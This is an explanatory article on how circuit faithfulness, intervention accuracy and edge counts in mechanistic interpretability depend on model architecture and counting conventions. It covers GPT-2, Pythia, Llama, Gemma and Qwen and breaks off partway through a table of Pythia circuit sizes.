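# Comparing circuit and intervention metrics across language models of different sizes and architectures

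## What circuits, faithfulness scores and intervention accuracy measure

Circuit metrics and intervention metrics describe how a language model carries out a task internally. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining its internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs. One metric is the share of a model's internal connections that an explanation keeps. Another is how much of the model's behaviour those connections reproduce on their own. A third is how often a change to the model's internal state alters the output as the explanation predicts. Much of the early work used one model, GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters. Researchers now report the same metrics for models with several billion parameters and a different internal design, often side by side in one table. Whether the results can be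 compared across models depends on what the metrics measure.

### The model as a graph

The language models compared here are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each token position as a *residual stream*. Each layer takes input from the stream and adds its output back, so after any layer the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all layers so far. The model's width, or d_model, is the length of this vector, which ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The model's depth is its number of layers, which is 12 in GPT-2 Small and 96 in GPT-3.

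Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. An attention head moves information from one token position to another. It computes a query, a key and a value, all short vectors, from the stream at each position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights, and writes the weighted sum of the values into the stream at the query's position. Earlier parts of the model can therefore affect a head through three separate inputs. The query and key inputs determine where the head attends, and the value input determines what it copies. An MLP block processes each position separately, expanding the vector into a larger space, applying a nonlinear function and compressing the result back to the model's width. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists variants of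 these parts in newer models, including grouped-query attention, in which several heads share their keys and values (as in Llama 3), and mixture-of-experts blocks, in which only some of the MLPs run for a given token (as in DeepSeek-V3).

Because the stream is a sum, the input to any head or MLP block is also a sum, with one term for each earlier part of the model. This lets us draw the model as a network. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses heads and MLP blocks as nodes and draws an edge wherever one node's output enters another's input. This network is the *model graph*. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, but its graph has 32,491 edges under the paper's conventions, because each node feeds all the nodes downstream of it. A *circuit* is a subset of the graph that researchers propose carries out a given task. They hope the subset is small, and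 Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges.

### Patching and ablation

The usual example is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in GPT-2 Small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". It can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that is left. Researchers grade the model by its *logit difference*, which is its raw score (logit) for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". The difference is positive when the model scores the right name higher. Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, and GPT-2 Small scored the right name higher in 99.3% of cases.

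To find out which parts of the model produce the behaviour, researchers pair the prompt with a corrupted version that lacks the decisive information: "When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave an apple to". Neither Mary nor John occurs twice now, so the model scores the two names about equally. *Activation patching* uses three runs. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and then on the corrupted one, storing the internal activations. In the third run, the model processes one of the prompts again while the researcher replaces the activation of one chosen part with its value from the other prompt. If the researcher puts a head's corrupted output into the clean run (noising), a fall in the logit difference shows that the head carried information needed for the task. The researcher can also put the head's clean output into the corrupted run (denoising), where a rise shows that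 this output is enough to restore some of the behaviour.

An *ablation* is a patch that removes a part's task information. The crudest kind replaces the part's output with zero. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later parts rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant offset. They instead used the part's average output over prompts with the same sentence pattern but three unrelated names. This average removes the information about which name a head's output indicated, but preserves the fact that it indicated a name. A counterfactual ablation uses the value from the paired corrupted prompt, as in the Bob example. This has the advantage of using a value the model does produce on some input, and it removes only what differs between the two prompts. The choice of replacement value can change a circuit's score materially.

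Removing one part can also change what the others do. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that normally copy "Mary" to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. An ablation therefore measures how the model behaves without a part, which can differ from what the part contributes in the intact model.

### The faithfulness ratio

To test a circuit as a whole, researchers ablate everything outside it. In the procedure of Hanna and colleagues the model runs on the clean prompt, and each node's input is a mixed sum. Edges inside the circuit deliver whatever the earlier node produces in this run, and edges outside it deliver what that node produced on the corrupted prompt. If the circuit keeps every edge, this is just the ordinary model. If it keeps none, the result is the same as running the model on the corrupted prompt, and this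 *empty circuit* supplies the zero point of the scale. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full model and ∅ the empty circuit.

Wang and colleagues propose a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small. They selected only among the heads and left all the MLP blocks running. Ablating the other heads lowers the logit difference from 3.56 to 3.10. If the empty circuit scores exactly 0, as it would if the logits for Mary and John were equal, faithfulness is 3.10/3.56, or 0.87. If the empty circuit instead scores 0.50, perhaps because whichever name comes first gets a slightly higher logit, the same circuit in the same model has a faithfulness of (3.10 − 0.50)/(3.56 − 0.50) = 2.60/3.06, or 0.85.

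Faithfulness scores can exceed 1. GPT-2 Small also has heads that push *against* the right name, so a circuit without them can have a larger logit difference than the full model. With the zero point at 0, a logit difference of 4.00 would give a faithfulness of 1.12. A score above 1 may suit someone looking for the parts that help with the task, but it is a problem for someone trying to reproduce the model's behavior, including its flaws.

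A high faithfulness score also doesn't show that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that push against the correct answer, and found it about as faithful as their full 26-head circuit. But when they removed further heads from both the smaller circuit and the model, the two diverged. Even for the full circuit, a search for the most damaging set of heads to remove found a gap of up to 3.09 between circuit and model, or 87% of the original logit difference.

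### Finding a circuit

The most direct way to find a circuit is to test edges one by one. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automated this with a method called ACDC. Working backwards from the output, ACDC replaces each edge's value with its corrupted value, measures the change in the task score, and deletes the edge if the change is below a threshold. Each test requires a run of the model, which makes the method slow with 32,491 edges. Larger models have more edges, and each run takes more compute.

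Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once. For an edge from node u to node v, it multiplies the change in u's output between the two prompts by the gradient of the loss at v's input, that is, by how steeply the loss responds to a small change there:

score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and the loss L is the task score with its sign reversed. Two forward runs and one backward run are enough to score every edge in the graph. If the loss is flat at the clean prompt but changes closer to the corrupted one, the gradient is near zero, and an important edge wrongly gets a score near zero. Hanna and colleagues' variant, EAP-IG, instead averages the gradient over several blends of the clean and corrupted token vectors (five in their experiments). The researcher then builds the circuit from the highest-scoring edges,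 up to a chosen number.

Learned-mask methods find circuits by giving each edge an adjustable weight. Gradient descent tunes the weights to keep the model's output close to the original while pushing as many weights as possible to zero. The circuit consists of the edges whose weights end up above a cut-off. According to Barez and colleagues, these methods usually find sparser circuits than the alternatives, but they involve some randomness and are sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

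### Locating a causal variable

A circuit shows where in the model a task runs, but not what the parts compute. To study that with intervention accuracy, a researcher first proposes an algorithm. For two-digit addition, it might be the one children learn at school: add the ones digits, carry 1 if they reach ten, and add the carry to the tens. The researcher then hypothesizes that some hidden vector in the model holds the carry digit. An *alignment map* makes this hypothesis precise by re-expressing the vector in new coordinates, for instance by rotating it, and specifying which ones hold the carry.

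An *interchange intervention* then tests the map. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, the model is given "17+25=", where the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. The researcher overwrites the coordinates mapped to the carry with the values they take when the model is given "30+47=", where the carry is 0. If those coordinates hold the carry and nothing else, the model should now answer 32. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such trials in which the model gives the output that the algorithm predicts. An intervention that does nothing still counts as a success for about half of all random pairs of sums, because both sums have the same carry and the predicted answer doesn't change.

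*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy network to show why the choice of coordinates matters. The network takes two true-or-false inputs, coded as 1 and 0, and answers "true" if both are true. Its two hidden units hold the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" when the units add up to more than 1.8. On (false, true) the units hold −0.34 and 0.94, and on (true, true) they hold 0.60 and 1.28. If the first unit held the first input, copying its value from the (true, true) run into the (false, true) run should flip the answer to "true". But the units then add up to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays "false". When the rotation is undone, so that each coordinate equals one input, every swap gives the result the algorithm predicts. The network is the same in both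 tests, so the difference comes from the map between its hidden units and the algorithm's variables. The paper's proposed method, distributed alignment search, learns the rotation by gradient descent to maximise agreement with the algorithm, so the resulting IIA depends on how much freedom the map has as well as on the model.

Faithfulness and IIA are related. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) bring patching, ablation, circuit analysis and alignment search under a single theory of when a simple causal model describes a complicated one. The two metrics still have different units, so a score of 0.87 is a fraction of a logit difference for faithfulness but a fraction of trials for IIA.

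### Better method, smaller circuit, same mechanism

Readers can put three questions to a table of these scores, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

To compare discovery methods on a given model, researchers keep the model, task, corrupted prompts and ablation fixed and vary only the method. Mueller and colleagues designed their benchmark for this, and they state that its circuit metrics are meant to compare discovery methods, not individual circuits. One of the metrics, CMD, is the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and the ideal value of 1, averaged over circuit sizes, so lower is better. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, EAP-IG scores 0.08, a learned-mask method 0.20 and random circuits 0.73. These scores are good evidence that EAP-IG is the better method for that model and task.

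*Which of two models has the smaller or cleaner circuit?* The same table doesn't settle this. On the same questions, EAP-IG scores 0.06 in Gemma-2 2B and 0.14 in Llama-3.1 8B, but this doesn't show that Llama's circuit is messier, because the two models also differ in their graphs, the full model's logit difference, the zero point and perhaps the quality of EAP-IG's estimates. Researchers still make comparisons of this sort. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applies EAP-IG to Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-2 Small and selects in each the smallest circuit that reaches 85% faithfulness.

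Which model has the smaller circuit can depend on the faithfulness threshold. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares a standard model with an adversarially trained one on IOI. At 85% faithfulness the two circuits are the same size. Above that, the standard model's faithfulness levels off as its circuit grows, while the other model's keeps rising, so the standard model needs a much larger circuit to get close to full faithfulness. Yet the area under the whole curve of faithfulness against circuit size favours the standard model, which reverses the ranking given by circuit size near full faithfulness.

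Overlap between circuits is weak evidence of whether two models use the same mechanism, because even within a single model, circuits with different edges can implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to copy a sequence, and only the frequency of the words in it varied. The circuits differed in their edges, but edges that appeared only in the rare-word circuits also helped with common words. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the performance.

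Comparing circuits between two models is also difficult because head 9 in layer 6 of one has no designated counterpart in the other. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) learns to map the importance scores of nodes in a smaller model onto a larger one. On subtraction problems in three pairs of Llama-3 models, the circuits it predicts are about as faithful as those found directly in the larger model. This is evidence of a shared mechanism only if a generic sparse selection of nodes would have been less faithful, and the paper sets out to run that control.

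### What "comparable" means

Scores from two models are *comparable* when a difference between them reflects a difference in the models rather than in how they were measured. Using the same code and settings does not guarantee this. For example, when Mueller and colleagues tested for the carry digit, their best alignment map reached an IIA of 44% in Gemma-2 and 65% in Llama-3.1. They looked at the same two places in both models, the last token of the second number and the last token of the prompt. But Llama-3.1 reads a two-digit number as one token and Gemma-2 reads it as two, which the researchers think probably explains the gap. They also allow that neither model may have a carry variable, or that it may take a form their maps cannot pick out. On this evidence, the 21-point gap does not measure how much better Llama-3.1 represents the carry.

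## Counting the edges of a model

Researchers usually give a circuit's size as a percentage of the edges in the model graph. To compare these percentages between two models, a reader has to know how many edges each graph contains and which connections count as separate edges. The total depends mostly on the number of layers and attention heads per layer, but also on counting conventions, which can make two counts for the same model differ by a factor of almost three.

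### Deriving the count

For a model with L layers and H attention heads per layer, the graph's nodes are the heads, the MLP blocks, an input node for the token vectors that enter the first layer, and an output node for the final logits.

Number the layers from 0 to L − 1. At the start of layer l, the residual stream is the sum of the input and the outputs of l earlier layers, each with H heads and one MLP block. The sum therefore has 1 + l(H + 1) terms, and each term is one edge into anything that takes its input at that point. Adding this up over all the layers gives

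S = L + (H + 1) · L(L − 1)/2

S is the number of edges there would be if each layer took input from the stream only once, at its start. The edges of the full graph fall into three groups:

- Edges into heads: qHS. Here q is 1 if a head's query, key and value inputs count as one input, and 3 if they count separately.
- Edges into MLP blocks: S if the blocks run in parallel with attention, and S + LH if they follow it.
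- Edges into the output: 1 + L(H + 1), one from the input and one from every head and MLP block.

The extra LH edges arise because in most transformers a layer's MLP block comes after its H heads, so its input includes their outputs. In a parallel design, the heads and the MLP block both read the stream as it stood at the start of the layer, and the model then adds their outputs to the stream. GPT-J uses this design, according to *transformer_lens.HookedTransformerConfig*, a documentation page for TransformerLens, a library for inspecting and replacing a model's activations. A head in a parallel model can't pass anything to the MLP block of its own layer, so a computation that needs a head and then an MLP block takes two layers.

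GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and the MLP block follows attention in each layer. S is 12 + 13 × 66 = 870. With separate query, key and value inputs, the heads receive 3 × 12 × 870 = 31,320 edges, the MLP blocks receive 870 + 144 = 1,014, and the output receives 157. The total of 32,491 matches the count in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*. That paper lists only the heads and MLP blocks as nodes, but its edge total also includes edges from the input and edges to the output.

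### Checking it against Pythia

Makou and colleagues list edge counts for five Pythia models. The formula reproduces all five counts if q is 1 and the MLP blocks run in parallel with attention.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Width | S | q | MLP blocks | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 12 | 768 | 870 | 3 | after attention | 32,491 |
| Pythia-70m | 6 | 8 | 512 | 141 | 1 | parallel | 1,324 |
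| Pythia-160m | 12 | 12 | 768 | 870 | 1 | parallel | 11,467 |
| Pythia-410m | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 4,716 | 1 | parallel | 80,581 |
| Pythia-1b | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 1,096 | 1 | parallel | 10,009 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 4,716 | 1 | parallel | 80,581 |

The other conventions do not fit. Pythia-70m would have 1,372 edges if its MLP blocks followed attention and 3,580 if the query, key and value inputs counted separately. A reader who knows how many layers and heads a model has can therefore usually tell which conventions produced a published edge count.

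The table gives Pythia-160m about a third as many edges as GPT-2 Small, although both have 12 layers of 12 heads. Nearly all of this difference comes from the choice of q in counting edges. With q = 3, Pythia-160m would have 32,347 edges, only 144 fewer than GPT-2 Small. Those 144 are missing because a parallel design has no edge from a head to the MLP block in the same layer.

### Heads and layers set the size

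The next table applies the formula to the four language models in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. The figures for Gemma, Qwen and Llama are calculated from the formula, not taken from published counts. The calculations assume that every head has separate query, key and value inputs and that MLP blocks follow attention.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Edges | 1% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
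| GPT-2 Small (117M parameters) | 12 | 12 | 32,491 | 325 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 26 | 8 | 74,218 | 742 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 24 | 14 | 179,749 | 1,797 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 1,592,881 | 15,929 |

A circuit with 1% of the edges has 325 edges in GPT-2 Small and 15,929 in Llama-3.1 8B. The Llama circuit has about half as many edges as GPT-2 Small's entire graph.

A model's parameter count is a poor guide to how many edges it has. Qwen-2.5 0.5B has about a quarter of Gemma-2 2B's parameters but 2.4 times as many edges, because it has 14 heads per layer and Gemma has 8. Pythia-1b has more than twice the parameters of Pythia-410m but an eighth of its edges.

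The edge count depends mainly on the total number of heads. With q = 3, it is roughly 1.5 times the square of that total. For Llama-3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, this approximation gives 1.57 million edges, close to the exact figure. For Gemma-2 2B, which has only 208 heads, it is about 13% too low. Doubling either the depth or the heads per layer roughly quadruples the number of edges. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* counts 528 heads and MLP blocks in the 1B model of the Llama-3 family and 1,056 in the 8B model. Both have 32 heads per layer, but the 8B model is twice as deep. The exact formula gives 386,713 edges for the 1B model and 4.1 times as many for the 8B model.

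The formula does not include width. Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b have the same number of edges, although the second is twice as wide. Each edge counts once in both models, even though it carries twice as many numbers in the larger one. MLP blocks also grow with width, but each remains a single node.

The size of a model's attention heads affects what a circuit can show. Pythia-1b divides a width of 2,048 among 8 heads and Pythia-410m divides a width of 1,024 among 16, so each head's queries, keys and values have 256 numbers in Pythia-1b and 64 in Pythia-410m. One head in Pythia-1b may do several jobs that Pythia-410m spreads over several heads. If so, Pythia-1b would seem to use fewer parts for the task, because an edge circuit can't separate the jobs done inside a single head.

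### One input per head or three

When a head's query, key and value have separate edges, a circuit can keep an earlier MLP block's effect on where the head attends and drop the content that block supplies to the head. If the edges are merged, the circuit has to keep both or drop both.

Converting a circuit size from one convention to the other requires knowing how many inputs the task needs on each route, as well as the total number of edges. Suppose a circuit in Pythia-160m keeps 1,000 merged edges, all of them into heads, or 8.7% of the 11,467-edge graph. If the task needs all three inputs on every route, the circuit has 3,000 edges in the finer graph, or 9.3%. If it needs only one input on each route, 1,000 edges are enough, or 3.1%. The two papers' percentages can therefore agree closely or differ by a factor of almost three.

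Merging also affects which edges a method finds. In edge attribution patching, merging the three inputs adds their gradients, so the merged edge's score is the sum of the three separate scores. An edge that helps the task through a head's query and harms it equally through the value gets a merged score of zero, and a method that ranks edges by score leaves it out.

Readers can't tell which convention a paper used just from the name of its software. AutoCircuit, a library for finding circuits, has code in *Graph utils* that stops with an error unless the user specifies whether a language model's query, key and value inputs are separate. The GPT-2 example in the library's *Circuit Discovery* tutorial makes them separate. Makou and colleagues also used AutoCircuit, but their edge counts fit only merged inputs.

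### When heads share keys and values

Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share keys and values. This saves memory during text generation because the model stores fewer keys and values for earlier tokens. Llama-3.1 8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads in every layer, according to *Grouped Query Attention (GQA)*, a glossary entry from the computer-vision company Ultralytics. Each key and value therefore serves four query heads.

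The figure of 1,592,881 edges is based on each head having its own key and value inputs, which would give 96 attention inputs per layer. The model actually has 48 per layer: 32 query inputs, 8 key inputs and 8 value inputs. Since S is 16,400 for this model, the edges into attention fall from 96 × 16,400 to 48 × 16,400, and the whole graph shrinks to 805,681 edges. In general, if each layer has G key-value heads, (H + 2G)S replaces 3HS. Edges into attention fall by a third if two query heads share each key-value head, by half if four do, and by at most two thirds however many share.

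GPT-2 Small has no sharing, so its count is the same under both conventions. Llama-3.1 8B's graph is 49 times as large as GPT-2 Small's under one and 25 times as large under the other.

TransformerLens supports both through a setting, off by default, that "ungroups" the shared keys and values. According to the source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/grouped_query_attention.py* (2026), when the setting is off, the library computes one key and one value per group and copies them to the individual heads only when it calculates the attention pattern and the heads' outputs. When it is on, the library copies the weights first, so every head computes its own key and value. The model's output on an ordinary prompt is the same either way.

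The difference between shared and ungrouped inputs appears when a researcher intervenes. With ungrouped inputs, a circuit can keep an edge into one head's key and ablate the same edge into its neighbour's key. The two heads then use different keys, which never happens in the real model, and this is a reason to count shared inputs once. But ungrouping gives every head the same three inputs in every model, and a researcher can see when only one head in a group of four depends on the information. If the inputs stay shared, the four heads' effects add up in a single score and may cancel.

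The choice matters most when only one of the models shares keys and values. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) look for circuits behind gendered words in Llama-3.1 8B and OLMo 7B. Both models have 32 layers of 32 heads, but every head in OLMo 7B has its own keys and values. The two graphs have the same number of edges with ungrouping, but without it Llama's has half as many as OLMo's, so the same number of retained edges is twice the percentage in Llama. A percentage for a model with grouped-query attention means little unless the paper gives the total number of edges or the ungrouping setting.

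### What a node or a neuron costs

Some methods select whole nodes, or single neurons within them, instead of edges. To put all of these on one scale, Mueller and colleagues define a *weighted edge count*:

|C| = Σ |Nᵤ ∩ N_C| / |Nᵤ|, summed over all edges (u, v) in C

Nᵤ is the set of neurons in node u, and N_C is the set of neurons in the circuit. A "neuron" is one coordinate of any hidden vector, so a node usually has d_model neurons, where d_model is the model's width. Each edge from u counts as 1 if the circuit keeps all of u's neurons and as 1/d_model if it keeps only one. Dividing the sum by the number of possible edges gives a percentage.

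Under this rule, a whole node in a circuit counts as all the edges that leave it. This is reasonable because, as *How to do patching fast* points out, patching all the edges out of a node is equivalent to patching the node. But it makes early nodes count for many more edges than late ones. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 Small has 396 edges to later heads, 12 to MLP blocks and 1 to the output, for a total of 409, or 1.26% of the edges in the graph. A head in the last layer has 2 outgoing edges. If a circuit made of whole nodes is limited to 1% of the edges, or 325, it can't include even one head or MLP block from the first three layers.

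Mueller and colleagues suggest that node-level methods probably score poorly because their circuits cannot be as sparse as edge circuits. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, choosing nodes by integrated gradients gives a CMD of 0.27 (lower is better), while choosing edges by a comparable method gives 0.03. This gap is weak evidence that the node-level method picked the wrong nodes, since its circuit had to include many edges that the other method could leave out.

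The share of edges that each node accounts for also depends on the size of the graph. An average node accounts for 0.64% of the edges in GPT-2 Small and 0.09% in Llama-3.1 8B, so a circuit limited to 1% of the edges can include one or two average nodes in the first model and about ten in the second. On IOI, the node-level method scores better in Llama-3.1 8B (0.19) than in GPT-2 Small (0.27), and some of that improvement may come from the circuit being able to grow in smaller steps.

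A model's width changes the fraction of an edge that each neuron counts as, but not the number of edges. Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b have the same graph, and under the conventions of Makou and colleagues a first-layer head has 392 outgoing edges in both. One neuron of that head counts as 0.38 of an edge in Pythia-410m and 0.19 in Pythia-1.4b. If both models used the same hundred neurons' worth of information, the wider one would appear to have a circuit half the size.

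Problems also arise when researchers count edges but test nodes. In what Makou and colleagues call *source-level* evaluation, selecting one of a node's outgoing edges keeps all of them in the circuit. *Edge-level* evaluation keeps only the selected edges. In GPT-2 Small, selecting one edge from a first-layer head would bring in the other 408 under source-level evaluation, but the reported size would include only the selected edge. Makou and colleagues found that source-level evaluation raised the apparent accuracy of their circuits by up to 85 percentage points. A size counted in selected edges and a score from source-level evaluation thus describe two different circuits, and the difference in accuracy between those circuits can be large enough to hide any difference between models.

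### Edges at separate token positions

The counts above include each edge once for the whole prompt, so a circuit keeps an edge at every token position or at none. Makou and colleagues pool positions this way, and so does AutoCircuit by default. If the user specifies a sequence length, AutoCircuit copies every edge for each position. GPT-2 Small then has 15 × 32,491 = 487,365 edges on a 15-token prompt.

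*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) also adds edges between positions. In its graph, three edges (query, key and value) link a head at one position to the same head at each position it can attend to. The number of these edges grows with the square of the prompt length. GPT-2 Small, with 144 heads, has about 50,000 of them for a 15-token prompt.

Haklay and colleagues separate positions because pooling them can distort an edge's score in two ways. A positive effect at one position can cancel a negative effect at another, which hides an important edge. Small effects at many positions can also add up to a higher score than a large effect at one position, which ranks an unimportant edge too high. To measure the cancellation, they ranked GPT-2 Small's edges on IOI twice, once with cancellation between positions and once without. The two lists of the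 top 1% of edges differed in 17.1% of their entries. When only the sample of prompts changed, the lists differed in only 3.9%. In a similar test for the second problem, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

They also compared circuit sizes on a task in which GPT-2 Small completes prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Circuits with position-specific edges had orders of magnitude fewer edges than pooled circuits and were about as faithful. Because the model and task were the same, a difference that large between two papers' edge counts need not reflect a difference between their models.

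Position-specific edge counts also depend on the tokenizer. Llama-3.1's tokenizer splits "17+25=" into four tokens and Gemma-2's splits it into six, so AutoCircuit would make four copies of each edge for Llama-3.1 and six for Gemma-2.

Haklay and colleagues offer a way around this, although they developed it for prompts of different lengths, not different models. They divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as the subject or the starting year, and build a graph with one position per span. "War" and "Black Plague" both fill the subject span, however many tokens they take up. If two models used the same spans, their graphs would have the same number of positions. However, the method still sums the scores within a span, so they can cancel in the model that splits the span into more tokens.

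### Granularity and minimality

A finer graph can make unnecessary parts harder to find, even though it lets a method discard more. Wang and colleagues call a circuit *minimal* if every node in it matters, meaning that for each node, there is some set of other nodes whose removal leaves a circuit where removing that node too would substantially change the task score. In a post from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, Niels and Iván give a toy example in which splitting a node turns a non-minimal circuit into a minimal one.

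In their example, node A solves the task alone. The model also has a part O that always outputs zero, and the final output is the sum of A and O. Under zero ablation, removing O never changes the output, so the circuit {A, O} isn't minimal. Now suppose that O consists of two nodes, one that always outputs −1 and one that always outputs +1. Removing either one shifts the sum and makes the answer wrong, so the circuit {A, −1, +1} counts as minimal, even though the model is the same and A alone is still enough.

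A different split gives the reverse result. If the graph has another node that adds −1 and +1 and passes on the sum, removing that node has no effect, so the test again finds something unnecessary. Whether a circuit is minimal can therefore depend on how the researcher divides the model into nodes.

The same thing can happen with edges. ACDC tests edges one at a time, so it would keep both edges of a cancelling pair, because removing either one changes the output. Splitting a head's input into query, key and value, ungrouping its keys or separating token positions creates more places for such pairs to occur. A graph with more edges may then yield a larger circuit even if the model uses no more of its components for the task. Niels and Iván suggest calculating the minimality score for every subset of nodes instead of each node alone. This would detect the pair in their example, but a circuit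 of only 20 nodes has more than a million subsets.

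## Choosing an edge budget for models of different sizes

A researcher who compares circuits in two models has to decide how many edges each circuit may keep. One option is to keep the same percentage of each model's edges, although this can give one circuit many times as many edges as the other. Another is to set the same performance target for both circuits and compare how many edges each needs to reach it. Different rules can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

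### Four rules and the questions they answer

Researchers can choose from four rules:

- Equal percentage: each circuit keeps the same share of its model's edges. The faithfulness scores then show how much of each model's behaviour that share of the graph reproduces.
- Equal count: each circuit keeps the same number of edges, such as 300. This suits someone who plans to examine the edges by hand, because 300 edges are about the same amount of work in any model.
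- Fixed faithfulness: each circuit grows until it reproduces a set share of its own model's behaviour, such as 85%. The sizes show how many edges each model needs for that share.
- Fixed task loss: each circuit grows until it performs the task to a set standard, whatever the full model's score. The sizes show how many edges each model needs to do the task equally well.

A fixed faithfulness and a fixed task loss can require very different performance from a circuit. Suppose every prompt has two possible answers, and the full model's logit difference is always 6 in model A and 3 in model B. If the empty circuits score 0, a faithfulness of 85% requires a logit difference of 5.10 from A's circuit and 2.55 from B's. The task loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the circuit gives the right answer, which is ln(1 + e^−d) for a logit difference of d. A target loss of 0.15 requires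 d = 1.82 from both circuits. That is 30% of A's logit difference and 61% of B's, so A's circuit can leave out most of what makes A confident. A fixed loss is therefore suited to comparing how many edges each model needs to do the task equally well, and a fixed faithfulness to comparing how many edges are needed to recover the same share of each model's own performance.

Neither target settles whether to compare percentages or counts, because the researcher still has to express the resulting size in one of them.

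### Changing the graph but not the model's behaviour

A thought experiment shows how much each unit depends on how a model is built. It follows from the edge formula alone and is not a published result. It starts with a circuit of 650 edges in GPT-2 Small, 2.0% of the graph's 32,491, and changes the model in two ways that don't affect its output.

The first change adds 12 layers whose heads and MLP blocks always output zero. These layers leave the residual stream unchanged, so the 24-layer model gives the same output as GPT-2 Small on every prompt, and the same 650 edges have the same faithfulness. But the graph now has 134,245 edges, and the circuit's share falls from 2.0% to 0.48%. Someone comparing percentages would wrongly conclude that the deeper model does the task with a circuit a quarter of the size.

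An equal-percentage budget would also favour the padded model. Two per cent of its graph is 2,685 edges. The new edges contribute nothing, so a good discovery method would use the whole budget on the original edges and keep 8.3% of them. The padded model would then seem easier to explain than GPT-2 Small, although the two compute the same thing.

The other change starts again from the 12-layer model and replaces every head with two heads of half the width. Both keep the original head's queries and keys, so they have the same attention pattern, but each carries only half of the value vector. Their outputs add up to the original head's output, so the model again behaves exactly as before. The graph now has 121,915 edges. Each edge between two heads has become four, because both ends have doubled, and each edge between a head and an MLP block has become two. If the 650-edge circuit has the same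 mix of edges as the whole graph, it now has about 2,440 edges, which is still 2.0% of the total.

Here the percentage is a better guide than the count, but it holds only roughly because the circuit's growth depends on which components the edges connect. If all 650 edges ran between heads, the circuit would grow to 2,600 edges, or 2.1% of the split model's edges. If they all ran between heads and MLP blocks, it would grow to 1,300, or 1.1%. Giving both models 650 edges would make the split model look worse than the original, since 650 edges in the split model are equivalent to about 173 in the original.

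So neither unit stays comparable under both changes. Real models can differ in both ways at once. A deep model may have many layers that hardly matter for a simple task, and a model with many narrow heads may use several heads for what another model does with one. Dividing by the number of edges that affect the task would correct for idle layers, but most edges in a trained model probably have some small effect, so the result would depend on how large an effect an edge needs to be counted. The two units are certain to agree only if the graphs have the same number of edges, as those of Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b do.

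### Circuit sizes in five Pythia models

Makou and colleagues studied five Pythia models, including that pair. Each prompt in their copying task consists of five random words, a target word, ten more random words, then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repetition with five other words, so nothing indicates which word to copy.

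The researchers used words from four frequency bands, plus a control condition that draws on all four in proportion to how common each word is in the training data. They generated three independent sets of prompts for each condition and ran ACDC on each set, which gave 15 circuits per model. They set ACDC's threshold in terms of KL divergence, which is 0 if the circuit and the full model give every possible next token the same probability, and rises as the probabilities become more different.

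A higher threshold gives a smaller, less accurate circuit, so choosing a threshold indirectly sets the edge budget. Makou and colleagues tried 11 thresholds per model on the control prompts. They kept those for which no other threshold gave both a smaller circuit and a lower divergence. They then filtered these by accuracy, divergence and expected circuit size for the model, and picked one of the remaining thresholds by hand. The circuit sizes therefore partly reflect what the researchers expected.

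The table shows the selected circuits. The last column gives the size of each model's circuit at a common threshold of 0.00063, which comes from the paper's check of neighbouring thresholds.

| Model | Edges in graph | Selected threshold | Edges in circuit | Share of graph | KL divergence | Edges at threshold 0.00063 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 1,324 | 0.00158 | 436 | 32.9% | 0.24 | 590 |
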